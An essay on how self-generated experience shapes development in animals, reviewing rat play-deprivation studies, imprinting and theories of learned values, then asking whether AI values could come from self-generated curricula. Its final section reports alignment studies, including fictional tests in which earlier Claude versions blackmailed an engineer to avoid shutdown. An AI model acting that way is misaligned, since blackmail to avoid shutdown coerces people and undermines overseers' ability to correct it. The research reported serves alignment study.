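In 2001 Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed that play prepares animals for surprises. A playing animal repeatedly loses control of its movements or of the situation. Because its partner is unlikely to hurt it, the animal can practise recovering its balance and staying calm at little risk.

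*Play fighting and the development of the social brain* (2023), a review of the rat research, concludes that play improves general skills that are useful in many social and non-social situations, and does not train specific movements. Rats reach for the nape when they play but bite the flanks in serious fights, so play fighting would not rehearse the attack they use as adults. The older idea that young animals play to rehearse adult movements may well be true of some other forms of play.

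Pellis and colleagues argue that the training-for-the-unexpected hypothesis requires actions that make the outcome unpredictable at particular moments in play. Variable behaviour alone is not enough to support the hypothesis, because an animal that is only exploring also varies what it does. The juvenile's unstable stance meets the requirement, though that does not show that the training works.

### Rearing rats without playful partners

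The easiest way to prevent play is to house a juvenile rat alone, but this also deprives it of grooming, huddling and all other social contact. Researchers have therefore housed juveniles with adult females, which sniff, groom and huddle with them but seldom play. In experiments from the 1970s that Pellis and colleagues review, these juveniles later showed the same kinds of deficit as other play-deprived rats. Juveniles that lived alone but spent an hour a day with another juvenile did not show these deficits.

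Play-deprived rats tend to overreact to harmless contact, such as another rat's sniffing, and to escalate encounters into fights. In a colony, they fail to submit to dominant males and keep attracting attacks.

Housing also affects the growth of neurons. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites, which often overgrow at first and are then pruned back. *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes an experiment in which juvenile rats lived with one sibling, three siblings, one adult or three adults. Living with even one sibling led to more pruning of certain dendrites in the medial prefrontal cortex. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the effect depended on the number of companions, whether or not they played.

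A juvenile rat housed with an adult might miss all play or only some parts of it. Pellis, Williams and Pellis (2017), in *Adult-Juvenile Play Fighting in Rats*, compared six pairs of juvenile females with six pairs of one juvenile and one adult female. They filmed each pair for ten minutes on two days, when the juveniles were 34 and 36 days old. Juveniles with adult partners played as much as the others but received far less play in return. Adults launched an average of 6.17 attacks in ten minutes, compared with 40.33 by juveniles in the matching role. When a juvenile attacked, an adult was more than twice as likely as another juvenile to dodge away. Adults that turned to face the juvenile usually kicked it off with a hind foot. Pairs with an adult wrestled less and reversed roles less often.

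So the benefit does not seem to come from the opportunity to attack. Earlier experiments support this. Isolated juveniles had daily sessions with a rat drugged so that it still attracted playful attacks but did not attack or defend itself. These sessions did not protect the juveniles from later cognitive deficits, but sessions with an undrugged partner did.

These experiments resemble the best tests of retinal waves, which changed the pattern of activity while keeping the amount the same. The resemblance is only approximate, because a pair in which one partner rarely attacks also has fewer exchanges overall. The 2017 study measured play but not its later effects, and its adults weighed more than twice as much as its juveniles.

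In *Quality not quantity*, Ham, Szabo and colleagues (2024) reared male Fischer 344 rats, a strain that usually plays little, with either another Fischer rat or a rat from the more playful Long–Evans strain. The Fischer rats reared with Long–Evans companions had poorer social skills as adults, and the neurons in their medial prefrontal cortex had larger dendritic trees. Ham and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in playing style may be to blame. But these rats had experienced less play as well as poorer play, so the experiment does not separate quality from quantity as cleanly as its title implies.

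### Weaker inhibition and a puzzling test result

Bijlsma, Omrani and colleagues prevented young male rats from playing with peers between 21 and 42 days of age (*Social play behavior is critical for the development of prefrontal inhibitory synapses*, 2022). The rats then had normal company until adulthood, when the researchers recorded signals in slices of their medial prefrontal cortex. Excitatory signals were normal, but inhibitory signals were weaker, and the neurons had fewer inhibitory synapses around their cell bodies. These differences remained after weeks of normal company, which suggests a sensitive period. In a follow-up, Bijlsma, Vanderschuren and Wierenga found that inhibition in the medial prefrontal cortex fell during the deprivation, while in the orbitofrontal cortex it fell only afterwards (*Social play behavior shapes the development of prefrontal inhibition*, 2023).

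The team also gave adult rats a probabilistic reversal task. In such tasks, one of two options yields a reward more often than the other, and the two swap after a rat has chosen the better option enough times. The rat has to detect the swap even though the better option sometimes goes unrewarded. Play-deprived rats completed more reversals than control rats, using a simpler strategy. If play makes rats more flexible, the deprived rats might be expected to complete fewer.

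An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the better option pays 80% of the time, the worse one pays 20% of the time, and they swap once a rat has chosen the better one eight times in a row. A rat that switches after every failure completes the run only if its first seven choices all pay:

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

A more stubborn rat switches only after two failures in a row. Its chance of avoiding two consecutive failures in those seven choices is about 0.81. It is slower to leave the worse option after a swap, but only by about 1.6 choices on average. The stubborn rat will therefore complete more reversals even though it pays less attention to its results.

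These rules are invented, but *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, a 2025 review, interprets the rats' actual strategy similarly. It describes the play-deprived rats as repeating choices instead of responding to feedback, and takes this as a sign of poorer flexibility. This is plausible, but the number of reversals does not establish it. Ignoring an occasional failure is sensible when good options often fail, so the result is better evidence that play changes how rats make decisions than that it improves their decisions.

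Bijlsma and colleagues also allowed some deprived rats an hour of play a day. This partly restored their usual performance on the task but did not prevent the loss of inhibition. Weaker inhibition therefore cannot fully explain the change in strategy.

### Separating play from company

Isolation is stressful, and in many older experiments the rats were still living alone when researchers tested them. *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* describes a cage designed to reduce both problems. A clear plastic divider with 98 holes, each 1.5 centimetres across, separated two siblings. They could see, hear, smell and touch each other but not wrestle. Other juveniles lived alone, and a third group lived in pairs without a divider. The separation lasted from day 26 to day 40 in one version and from day 21 to day 45 in another. The siblings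 then lived together again. The experiments used 196 rats of both sexes.

As adults, males raised behind the divider mounted females less often, were more aggressive towards intruders and spent more time near other rats. Males that had lived alone showed the same reduction in mounting, so contact through the divider had not prevented it. The researchers conclude that the lack of play caused these changes. That is the most likely explanation, but rats also cannot huddle or groom freely through a small hole. Housing a young rat with an adult allows huddling and grooming, though it has the other drawbacks described above.

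Females showed no lasting effects on the tests they took, yet the rats in the adult-housing experiments that linked play to dendritic pruning were female. These findings are compatible, since only the pruning experiments concern neurons and the tests measured behaviour. But they are a reason not to assume that a change in prefrontal neurons will produce a particular change in social behaviour.

Pellis and colleagues suggested in 2010 that play prepares animals for surprises by strengthening the prefrontal cortex's control over the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, so that a startled animal can still think and move well. They cited isolated rats that kept to the covered arms of a raised maze until they received an anti-anxiety drug. But in the divider study, neither the divider nor isolation had a lasting effect on anxiety-like behaviour. The earlier rats may have been anxious because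 they lived alone, not because they had missed play. Play might still teach rats to handle surprises, but it now seems less likely to do so by reducing fear in general.

A direct test would vary how unpredictable play is while keeping the amount of play the same. Experimenters already play with rats by hand, tickling and pinning them. They could give two groups of deprived juveniles the same number of bouts and wins, but have the wins follow a fixed pattern for one group and come unpredictably for the other. Training for the unexpected predicts that the second group would later cope better with new situations. If only contact matters, the groups should do equally well.

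### Risk without a playmate

Perhaps rats need some excitement and danger, and a playmate is only one way to get them. *Opportunities for risk taking during play alters cognitive performance* (2024) tested this with male and female rats. Some lived with others between days 21 and 42, while the rest could not play socially. Half of each group also spent time every day in a high-risk play environment. The researchers tested all the rats at about day 85.

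Depriving animals of social play changed their cognitive flexibility and weakened prefrontal inhibition in both sexes. Deprived females also showed less anxiety-like behaviour on a raised maze. Risky play strengthened inhibition in the medial prefrontal cortex in males but not females.

The researchers concluded that risk could not replace a playmate. If it could, the risky environment should have brought deprived rats close to normal. Bijlsma's thesis, *How social play experience shapes development*, similarly reports little interaction between the two treatments and suggests that social play and risk-taking affect development largely independently. A partner evidently provides something that a challenging environment does not, and an obvious candidate is wrestling with an animal that responds to each move.

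### Why some rats gain less from play

Not all rats with plenty of playmates become socially skilled. Ham (2025), in *Going Beyond the Dyadic Paradigm*, reared 54 males in groups of six and filmed their play on three days. At 80 days old, each rat met a stranger for ten minutes. These meetings started playfully, but 11 of the 54 turned into fights. Ham compared the 11 group-reared rats involved in fights with 11 whose meetings stayed peaceful.

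As juveniles, the two sets had launched similar numbers of attacks, about 23 and 25 a day. But the rats that later got into fights had made only 4.36 role reversals a day, compared with 9.46 for the others. The neurons Ham measured in their medial prefrontal cortex were also longer, averaging 6.38 millimetres in total length compared with 4.34 in the others, which suggests less pruning. Ferreira (2026), in *Early-age social play influences rat cognition*, summarises the published version of this experiment and concludes that the quality of juvenile play might help predict adult social skill.

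The evidence shows that the rats' play predicted their social competence, but not that it caused it. Ham did not control how the rats played, so those that reversed roles less may already have been socially awkward. In four of the 11 fights, the stranger was the only aggressor, so some rats may have been counted as incompetent because of the stranger they met. The share of play fights that included a reversal was also lower in the rats counted as incompetent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

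Another of Ham's experiments shows that experience before the play period can affect play. Ham separated pups from their mother and siblings for three hours a day between days 2 and 14. As juveniles, the separated pups played less with unfamiliar rats and reversed roles with them less often, though their role reversals with familiar partners were normal.

Small early differences could grow if other rats avoid a poor playmate. Ham and Pellis (2025), in *Groups of familiar male rats form unstable partner preferences when play fighting*, found that rats' favourite partners changed from day to day, but that they tended to choose partners that took turns. Some rats were regular favourites and others were seldom chosen. A rat that takes turns badly might therefore get less practice at it, much as a baby whose babbling is less mature gets fewer replies. However, this does not seem to explain the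 fights in Ham's groups, because companions attacked the future fighters about as often as they attacked the others, roughly 24 times a day.

### How far this applies to children

Children also wrestle and chase one another, taking turns and restraining themselves. Ham describes the evidence that this play improves their social skills as correlational or quasi-experimental, meaning that nobody randomly assigned children to play or not. In older observational studies, children who did more rough-and-tumble play tended to be more socially skilled. This may be partly because skilled children are more welcome in games, while children who turn play into fights may lose their playmates.

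Researchers cannot deprive children of play to find out what happens. *Toward a Neuroscientific Understanding of Play* adds that children's behaviour is hard to standardise, which is why most neuroscience on play uses animals, especially rats. Evidence from other species is limited, though experiments with Syrian hamsters have also linked juvenile play to social skills and the prefrontal cortex. Pellis and colleagues cite a preschool programme that improved children's cognitive control, but the results of a whole programme cannot show what play fighting contributes.

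Advice to parents and schools often goes further than this evidence. *2025 Position statement on active outdoor play* credits risky play with helping children manage fear and become more resilient. It counts rough-and-tumble play as risky play, along with climbing and exploring unknown terrain. *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years*, a systematic review, also includes play at high speed, with tools, and near water or fire. A benefit found for such a broad category could come from any of these kinds of play. If risk and social play have separate effects in children, as they seem to in rats, researchers need to study them separately.

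### A reward that does not contain the lesson

Rats play without being trained or rewarded with food. They will work for access to a playmate, and drugs that alter dopamine change how hard they work. *Continuous monitoring and machine vision* cites experiments in which juveniles came to prefer a place where they had played, and this preference weakened when a drug interfered with the play.

The pleasure seems to need little learning. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, researchers restricted rats' play from day 25 and tickled them by hand between days 35 and 45. Rats that had never been pinned, or whose experience of pins had been very one-sided, still responded positively at once, judging by the ultrasonic calls that some researchers compare to laughter. The rats could have played for about a week before the restriction began, so the experiment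 does not rule out all learning.

This reward makes a rat seek out play, but it does not specify what the rat will learn there. Suppose that a rat enjoys only reaching its partner's nape, and does so in a fraction p of their exchanges. Its partner enjoys the same thing, and stops playing sooner the less often it succeeds. If the number of exchanges before it stops is k(1 − p), the first rat's total reward is

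R = kp(1 − p).

With k at 100, a rat that wins 90% of its exchanges gets only ten exchanges and reaches the nape nine times. A rat that wins half gets 50 exchanges and reaches the nape 25 times, which is the maximum. The partner's behaviour could therefore teach the rat to hold back through trial and error, even though the rat's reward signal contains nothing about fairness or self-control.

Real partners are unlikely to follow such a simple formula, but Ham and Pellis's finding that rats choose partners that take turns suggests that restraint is rewarded. Rats may not have to learn all of this restraint. Their tactics mature in much the same way under different rearing conditions, and the juvenile's unstable stance may be largely inborn. If so, inborn habits would keep play balanced long enough for the rats to learn from each other.

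If a rat restrains itself only to get more play, it has learned a skill, not a new value. One result from the divider study might indicate a deeper change. Each day, one of two cagemates sat in a box under a funnel that dripped cold water, and the other could free it by pushing a lever. Pairs that lived with a divider did worse at this than pairs that could play. The divided rats may have cared less about their cagemate's distress, or they may have been slower to learn how the lever worked.

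Other results suggest that attraction to company does not depend on play. Juveniles that had lived alone or behind a divider still played readily when they got the chance. As adults, deprived males spent more time near other rats, and their preference between male and female company was normal. They mounted females less often, but the experiment does not establish whether the cause was weaker desire or poorer skill.

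## How much do values depend on self-generated experience?

Few of the experiments described so far can show whether experience changed what an animal wants or only what it can do or perceive. Self-generated experience could play one of three roles. It could build only skills and perception, which help the animal get what it already wants. It could build concepts that inborn rewards then attach to. Or it could determine what the animal loves or fears.

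A chick gains a skill when it learns to run faster, and a concept when it learns which hen is its mother. Learning the concept also directs an attraction it hatched with toward that particular hen. Experience would determine what the chick loves only if it also determined whether hens attract the chick at all. The distinction between gaining a concept and gaining a value is not perfectly sharp, because a lasting attachment to one hen is itself a value, even if the attraction behind it is inborn.

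### Where the evidence points so far

Most of the activities seem to build skill and perception. The evidence is strong for retinal waves, whose pattern shapes the wiring of the mouse visual system, and for subsong, which brings a finch's song closer to a template he already has. The evidence is weaker for twitches, because nobody has tested whether the forward model learns from them specifically. Play deprivation changes how rats behave towards one another, but it is unclear whether it changes what they want.

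Imprinting attaches an inborn attraction to a particular object, and there is strong evidence that exposure determines which object. Crawling may work similarly, if infants already dislike losing their balance and learn that edges bring on that feeling. One small randomised experiment supports this. Through babbling, infants probably learn who will answer them, but nobody knows whether they are born liking to be answered.

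Gottlieb's muted ducklings, which came to prefer another species' call to their own species' call, are the best candidate for a case where self-generated experience determines what an animal is attracted to. There is strong evidence that an embryo's own calls keep its preference selective, but it doesn't show that those calls create the attraction.

### How a crude detector can teach a concept

Learning a concept can take surprisingly little inborn help. Hands are hard to learn to recognise because they constantly change shape and seldom stand out in a scene, yet infants soon pay attention to what hands do. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a computer model that learned, without labels, to find hands in films of people.

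The model starts with a detector for "mover" events, in which something moving makes something stationary move or change. The detector divides the picture into squares of 30 by 30 pixels and looks for a fixed sequence in each. The square is still for at least two seconds, then motion enters it and leaves within a second. Afterwards the square is still for another two seconds but looks different. A hand taking a cup off a table produces this sequence, but a ball rolling past does not, because the table looks the same once the ball has gone. The detector does not need to recognise a hand, a cup or even an object.

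The model treats the area around each mover event as a probable picture of a hand, and about 65% of these pictures did contain one. The figure was 17% for areas chosen because they had a lot of motion, and 0.5% for areas chosen because they were visually striking. The researchers then trained a standard classifier on 2,500 of the mover pictures. In the test films, 97% of its detections were correct, but it found only 2% of the hands, mostly ones that were grasping something.

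The model then follows each hand it finds for up to two seconds, which provides pictures of the same hand in other shapes. It also learns where hands appear in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. When an arm is in a familiar position, the model can find the hand even if it looks unfamiliar, and so learn its appearance. It learns new arm positions from hands whose appearance it already recognises. After three passes through the films, the model did almost as well as one trained on hands that people had labelled.

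The model also uses mover events to learn where people are looking, since people usually look at an object as they take hold of it. At the start of each event, the model finds the person's face with a ready-made face detector and records the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where a new face is looking, it finds the ten most similar faces on record and averages their directions, giving closer matches more weight. With people it had never seen, it was nearly as accurate as two human observers. The model learns about both hands and gaze direction from mover events, although an essay in the magazine Asterisk describes gaze direction as learned from the concept of a hand.

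The model learned from other people's actions, not its own. Ullman and colleagues also trained a version on films of a person's own moving hands, shot from close to the head. When this version was used to find other people's freely moving hands, it was right about 15% of the time, compared with 97% for the mover-trained version at the same setting. For hands handling objects, it never reached 5%. Watching one's own hands seems to be poor preparation for recognising other people's, although infants can also feel their hands move, while the model had only the films. Infants may contribute more by choosing what to watch. They look for a long time at hands handling objects, which would show them more mover events.

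The model has no rewards, so it learns what a gaze is but doesn't come to value being looked at. That value would form only if an inborn reward became attached to the concept.

### Byrnes: a learning brain steered by inborn rewards

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a theory of how rewards become attached to concepts. It begins by dividing the brain into two parts. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random signals. The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth. They have their own simple senses, so they can react to a face or a looming shape before the cortex has learned what either one is.

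The hypothalamus and brainstem also send rewards and other teaching signals to the learning regions. A general learning system can learn to pursue almost anything, so Byrnes concludes that these signals largely determine what an animal comes to want. On this view, squirrels bury nuts and people seek status because different rewards trained broadly similar learning systems. The genome still specifies the learning rules and large-scale wiring of the learning regions, and how fast each part learns.

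Part of the evidence is that some wiring seems to be random in its details. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals. Similar cells in fruit flies connect differently from one fly to another, even when the flies are genetically identical. A region that receives randomly mixed signals has to learn what they mean. Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain an especially wide variety of cell types, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat a smaller set many times. This pattern fits Byrnes's division, but it does not show how many of the specialised circuits supply rewards, because some of them control reflexes such as swallowing, which has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing.

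A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that cells in the visual cortex already prefer lines of particular orientations in animals that have never opened their eyes. Byrnes allows that learning can start before birth, with retinal waves as "fake sensory data". That could explain the early preferences, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any early ability to even earlier learning. The best way to check is to alter the waves, and experiments in mice have shown that the waves shape some parts of the visual system but not others.

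To connect rewards with concepts, Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the hypothalamus or brainstem, using whatever is active in the learning regions. A simple learning rule illustrates the idea. Let s be 1 when an inborn circuit signals alarm at losing balance, and 0 otherwise. Let x be 1 when the infant's learned concept of an edge is active. The assessor predicts an alarm of wx, and each experience changes w by

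η(s − wx)x.

If w starts at 0 and η is 0.25, five alarming experiences at an edge raise w to 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76. The sight of an edge now produces about three-quarters of the alarm before the infant loses its balance, although the genome specifies nothing about edges. If the infant then encountered many edges without feeling unsteady, w would fall again. A fear that persisted anyway would need further explanation. According to Asterisk, neither the biology nor the algorithms of Byrnes's proposal are fully worked out.

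### Turner and Pope: ideas the genome cannot locate

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who study how to align AI with human values, build on Byrnes's picture but emphasize experience more. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) starts from the premise that people have to learn abstract ideas, such as death. The neurons that represent an idea probably differ from person to person. People who are blind from birth, for instance, use much of their cortex differently. The genome therefore cannot specify where thoughts about death will be, so it cannot specify a circuit that detects them and makes them frightening.

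The genome can specify circuits that respond to sweetness or to certain patterns from the retina, because the nerves involved grow in predictable places. Turner and Pope conclude that more abstract values must form during life, from fairly simple inborn rewards and the experiences that accompany them.

The two accounts differ partly in how they use the word "value". Byrnes notes in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* (2022) that Turner and Pope seem to use it for what Byrnes would call desires, such as a liking for a particular river or brand of chocolate. Byrnes guesses that describing a person's inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Nearly all values depend on experience if every liking counts as a value, but far fewer do if only the inborn rewards count.

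Readers of Turner's essay suggested indirect ways for the genome to reach a learned concept. One proposed that a simple inborn detector could select the right learned circuit early in development and then be replaced by it, as in imprinting. Another pointed out that animals regulated hunger and reproduction long before they had complex brains, so the genome could specify goals through signals from the body. Turner found this plausible but did not see how it would make love of family easier to specify.

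Both suggestions are compatible with the claim that no inborn circuit can read a learned idea directly. But they make the claim less important, because a crude detector that works at the right time can produce a very specific attachment. Turner has also become less confident in the claim. Turner's estimate of the chance that the genome can access several interesting kinds of mental event rose from 3% in August 2022 to 30% in October 2024, after researchers found a way to confine chosen kinds of learning to particular parts of an artificial network.

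### The nativist reply

Nativists think that natural selection has specified much of the content of human values in advance. Byrnes counts the psychologists Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby among the opponents of learning from scratch. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote *The heritability of human values* as a critique of Turner and Pope. He argues that selection can shape preferences because many species reliably avoid predators, choose suitable mates and care for their young. He adds that the genome builds hands and immune systems through interactions too complicated for anyone to follow, so our inability to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death is no evidence that they cannot.

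Turner replies that this evidence shows selection shaped the outcome, but is little help in explaining how. For example, an animal might avoid death because it has an inborn fear of death, or because it has separate fears of pain, suffocation and large predators. Its behaviour could look much the same in either case.

Miller also cites Cosmides and Tooby's point from the 1980s that development can rely on anything that stays the same from one generation to the next. Genes do not need to specify everything about space and causation if every child will encounter objects that obey the same physics. This makes nativists closer to their opponents than they may seem. A duck embryo's calls are also a reliable part of its environment, so a nativist can accept that the duckling needs to hear them and still think natural selection produced its preference.

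### What heritability can show

Miller's other main argument is that values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences between people:

h² = V_G / V_P,

where V_G is the genetic variation and V_P is the total. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, in which heritability averaged 49% and the family environment that siblings share usually had little effect. For political values, heritability is about 40%. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood. Miller argues that if people built their values from a few rewards common to everyone, genes should matter less than this, and their influence should decline with age.

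Pope replied that genes probably explain about half of the variation in values, and that the theory concerns how they do so. Byrnes suggested that genetic differences have more effect as people get older because people with different inborn rewards gradually find the ideas, friends and ways of life that suit them. Miller also pointed to genetic influences on wiring throughout the cortex, but Byrnes's theory already treats the large-scale wiring as inherited and only the fine detail as random.

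These replies are sound, because a value can be completely heritable and still depend completely on experience. Suppose that a person's fondness for company is

v = g × e,

where g is an inborn sensitivity to other people's responses and e is how many responses the person has received. If e is the same for everyone, all the variation in v comes from g, and heritability is 100%. Yet if e were zero, nobody would be fond of company.

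Twin studies can also mislead when e varies between families. Researchers estimate heritability from how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. In the formula, a responsive family has a larger effect on a child with a high g, and identical twins share both the family and g. Twin models count such interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability, as Sasha Gusev, a critic of twin studies, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*.

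Self-generated experience raises the heritability estimate further. If a baby with a high g babbles more and so gets more replies, its e also rises, and a twin study counts the effect of those extra replies as genetic. Values can therefore be highly heritable and still depend heavily on experience children generate for themselves. Miller's evidence counts against any theory in which everyone starts with identical rewards, but it cannot show how much rewards depend on experience to produce a value.

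### Two animals with the same genome

In a thought experiment, two animals have the same genome and inborn rewards. One develops normally, but the other cannot generate some kind of experience for itself, such as retinal waves or feedback from its limbs, so an experimenter supplies equivalent data. If both animals end up with the same values, those values do not depend on whether the animal generated the data itself.

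A recording of the first animal's retinal waves could in principle replace the second animal's exactly, because the waves do not depend on what the animal does. Movement is harder to replace, because even if a recording reproduced every sensation, the sensations would no longer follow from the second animal's motor commands. To keep that link, the experimenter would need a device that responds to the animal, as a toy can respond to a baby's babbling in place of a parent.

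With a perfect replacement, all the positions predict that both animals will have the same values. The positions disagree more if the second animal receives a recording unrelated to its actions. Byrnes's account suggests that this animal could still learn which things predict reward, and so want much the same things but be worse at getting them. Turner and Pope think of values as influences that affect decisions and that reward has strengthened. Rewards that arrived regardless of what the animal did could strengthen the wrong influences, so its values might differ more from the first animal's. Nativists would expect the least difference, as long as the recording contained the regularities that development relies on.

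Changing the data and the rewards separately would be more informative. With different data and the same rewards, Turner and Pope should expect the animals' values to diverge considerably. Byrnes should expect the animals to become attached to different things but keep the same basic drives, and nativists should expect either normal values or a failure to develop them. With the same data and different rewards, Byrnes should expect the largest change.

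Gottlieb's work with ducks comes closest to the replacement experiment. Muted embryos kept their preference only when they heard recorded calls at the right rate, so the preference depended on the content of the calls, not on whether the embryos made them. In Bolhuis and Johnson's yoked experiment, chicks that had no control over an object became as attached to it as chicks that made it appear. For these early attractions, data from outside seems to work as well as the animal's own.

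Control matters more when it is part of what the animal learns or enjoys. Watson's two-month-old infants apparently enjoyed making a toy move, and a recording could not replace that experience. The evidence is inconclusive for learning to avoid drops, because Held and Hein's carried kittens may have failed to learn only because they weren't paying attention, and the powered-cart study had no comparison group of infants who rode without steering.

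Changing an animal's inborn rewards is much harder. The transplants of quail brain tissue into chicken embryos may have changed them, since the chicks preferred quail calls. But the transplants might also have altered the calls that the embryos made and heard, and so changed their training data too. Researchers could test these explanations by muting embryos with the transplants and playing chicken calls to some and quail calls to others. Both groups should prefer quail calls if the preference is inborn, while each group should prefer the calls it heard if the preference comes from early experience.

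## Could AI values be specified through a self-generated curriculum?

A duck's genome doesn't have to describe a mallard's call in full, because the embryo's own calls keep its preference for that call selective. Designers might specify an AI system's values in a similarly indirect way, by writing a short specification that makes the system produce, in a suitable order, the experience from which its values form.

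To teach an AI system honesty, designers could write a reward function that scores each answer for truthfulness, or hand-pick data by finding or writing every example of an honest conversation. With a self-generated curriculum, they would instead write a page about honesty and a procedure by which the system invents situations that call for it, beginning with easy cases, works through them and learns from the results.

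The proposal depends on four premises:

1. A compact generator can produce data that reliably teach.
2. What the data teach can be a value and not just a skill.
3. Designers can find such a generator without evolution's long trial and error.
4. The result survives later training on reward.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of educating a machine is older than the field of AI. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested simulating a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, note that Turing saw reward and punishment as only part of this education, and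 thought the teacher might not fully understand the machine's internal state.

In a self-generated curriculum, the learner does much of the work of supplying lessons, which Turing left mostly to a teacher. Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a blank notebook also fits young animals poorly. A chick hatches ready to approach things that move like animals, and a finch raised without a tutor still sings.

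*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for language models. Developers usually pretrain these models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and shape their conduct mostly afterwards. Aydin and colleagues would have an existing model rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I", who reads books, talks to teachers and reflects on what they say. Lessons on honesty would start with simple definitions, move on to historical cases of corruption, and end with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. This is the closest published version of the proposal, but the learner does not produce its own lessons, and the paper describes the idea without testing it.

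### From a short text to billions of words

Biology offers good evidence that a compact generator can produce useful training data. A retina needs only simple rules to make waves that help wire the visual system, and artificial networks pretrained on simulated waves learn motion prediction sooner.

AI developers began doing something comparable with values in 2022, when Anthropic introduced constitutional AI. The developers wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, which a model used to criticise and revise its own answers and to judge which of two answers was better. The model then learned from the results. This counts as self-generated data because it depends on the model's own answers. *Open Character Training* (2025) applies the approach to a model's wider character, adding training text in which the model reflects on itself. The researchers warn that their evaluation may be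 circular because it relied partly on other models.

Later projects expanded a constitution much further. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, took 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of their pretraining set, and had a language model write a short first-person reflection on each in the light of a constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, which makes

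51.4 × 10⁶ × 53 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁹ tokens.

If the constitution were 10,000 tokens long, this would be a 270,000-fold expansion.

However, a constitution can be this short only because the model that reads it has already learned what words like "harm" and "honesty" mean. The model that wrote the reflections has about 35 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits, over 90 times what a human genome could hold. This makes the model more like a finch's tutor, which supplies the details of a song that the genome leaves out, than like a retina, which makes waves without any such store of information. The designers of an AI system therefore specify less than it seems, and whatever the model absorbed from human writing can end up in the lessons.

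### Whether the lessons are values

The animal evidence is weaker for the premise that self-generated data can teach a value. Most of the activities seem to build skills and perception, and even the muted ducklings probably started with an inborn attraction to certain sounds.

Language models may be easier to influence this way than animals are. An animal can learn what others do without wanting to do the same, but a language model acts by predicting text. If it learns to predict that AI assistants behave well, it will tend to behave well when developers give it the role of an AI assistant.

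Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They generated millions of documents, including news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the training text for one model. The researchers then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between two actions. On questions with matching documents, a model trained on neither set chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Documents about badly behaved AIs had much less effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the first group of questions and did not raise it on the second.

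A model might pick the good option only because it recognises the expected answer, so Minder and colleagues used dilemmas in which two good things conflict. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug contains fabricated results, and must either report them or keep the drug available to patients. Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. Ordinary models ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained on the same reflections only at the end of pretraining.

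That looks like a sensitive period, but the evidence conflicts. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of training. Their documents resembled their test questions more closely, which may be why adding them late was enough. Minder and colleagues also found that late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Neither team arranged the material from simple to complex, so these experiments don't test whether values need a curriculum in a particular order.

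Both teams also measured choices between written options. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked at what models did when they could act. In fictional tests, earlier versions of Anthropic's model Claude had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team expanded Claude's constitution into documents about Claude and stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so training must have changed something more general than the model's response to blackmail, whether a value or an expectation about how AIs behave.

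### Finding a generator that works

Biology gives no reason to expect that designers can find a good generator quickly, since natural selection acted on variants across vast numbers of animals and eliminated the failures. Designers do have some advantages, because they can read the training material and directly compare recipes for generating it.

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write its own training conversations, in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. The model drafted and revised each question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. After training on these conversations, the same model misbehaved in about 1% of the team's tests, down from 22%. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, the rate was 19%. Leaving out the revision of the questions made almost no difference.

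Minder and colleagues found that the details of their reflections mattered too. In smaller models, third-person reflections and plain summaries did little to help the model follow the constitution. Such results would have been hard to predict, so designers still seem to need trial and error, although far less than evolution did.

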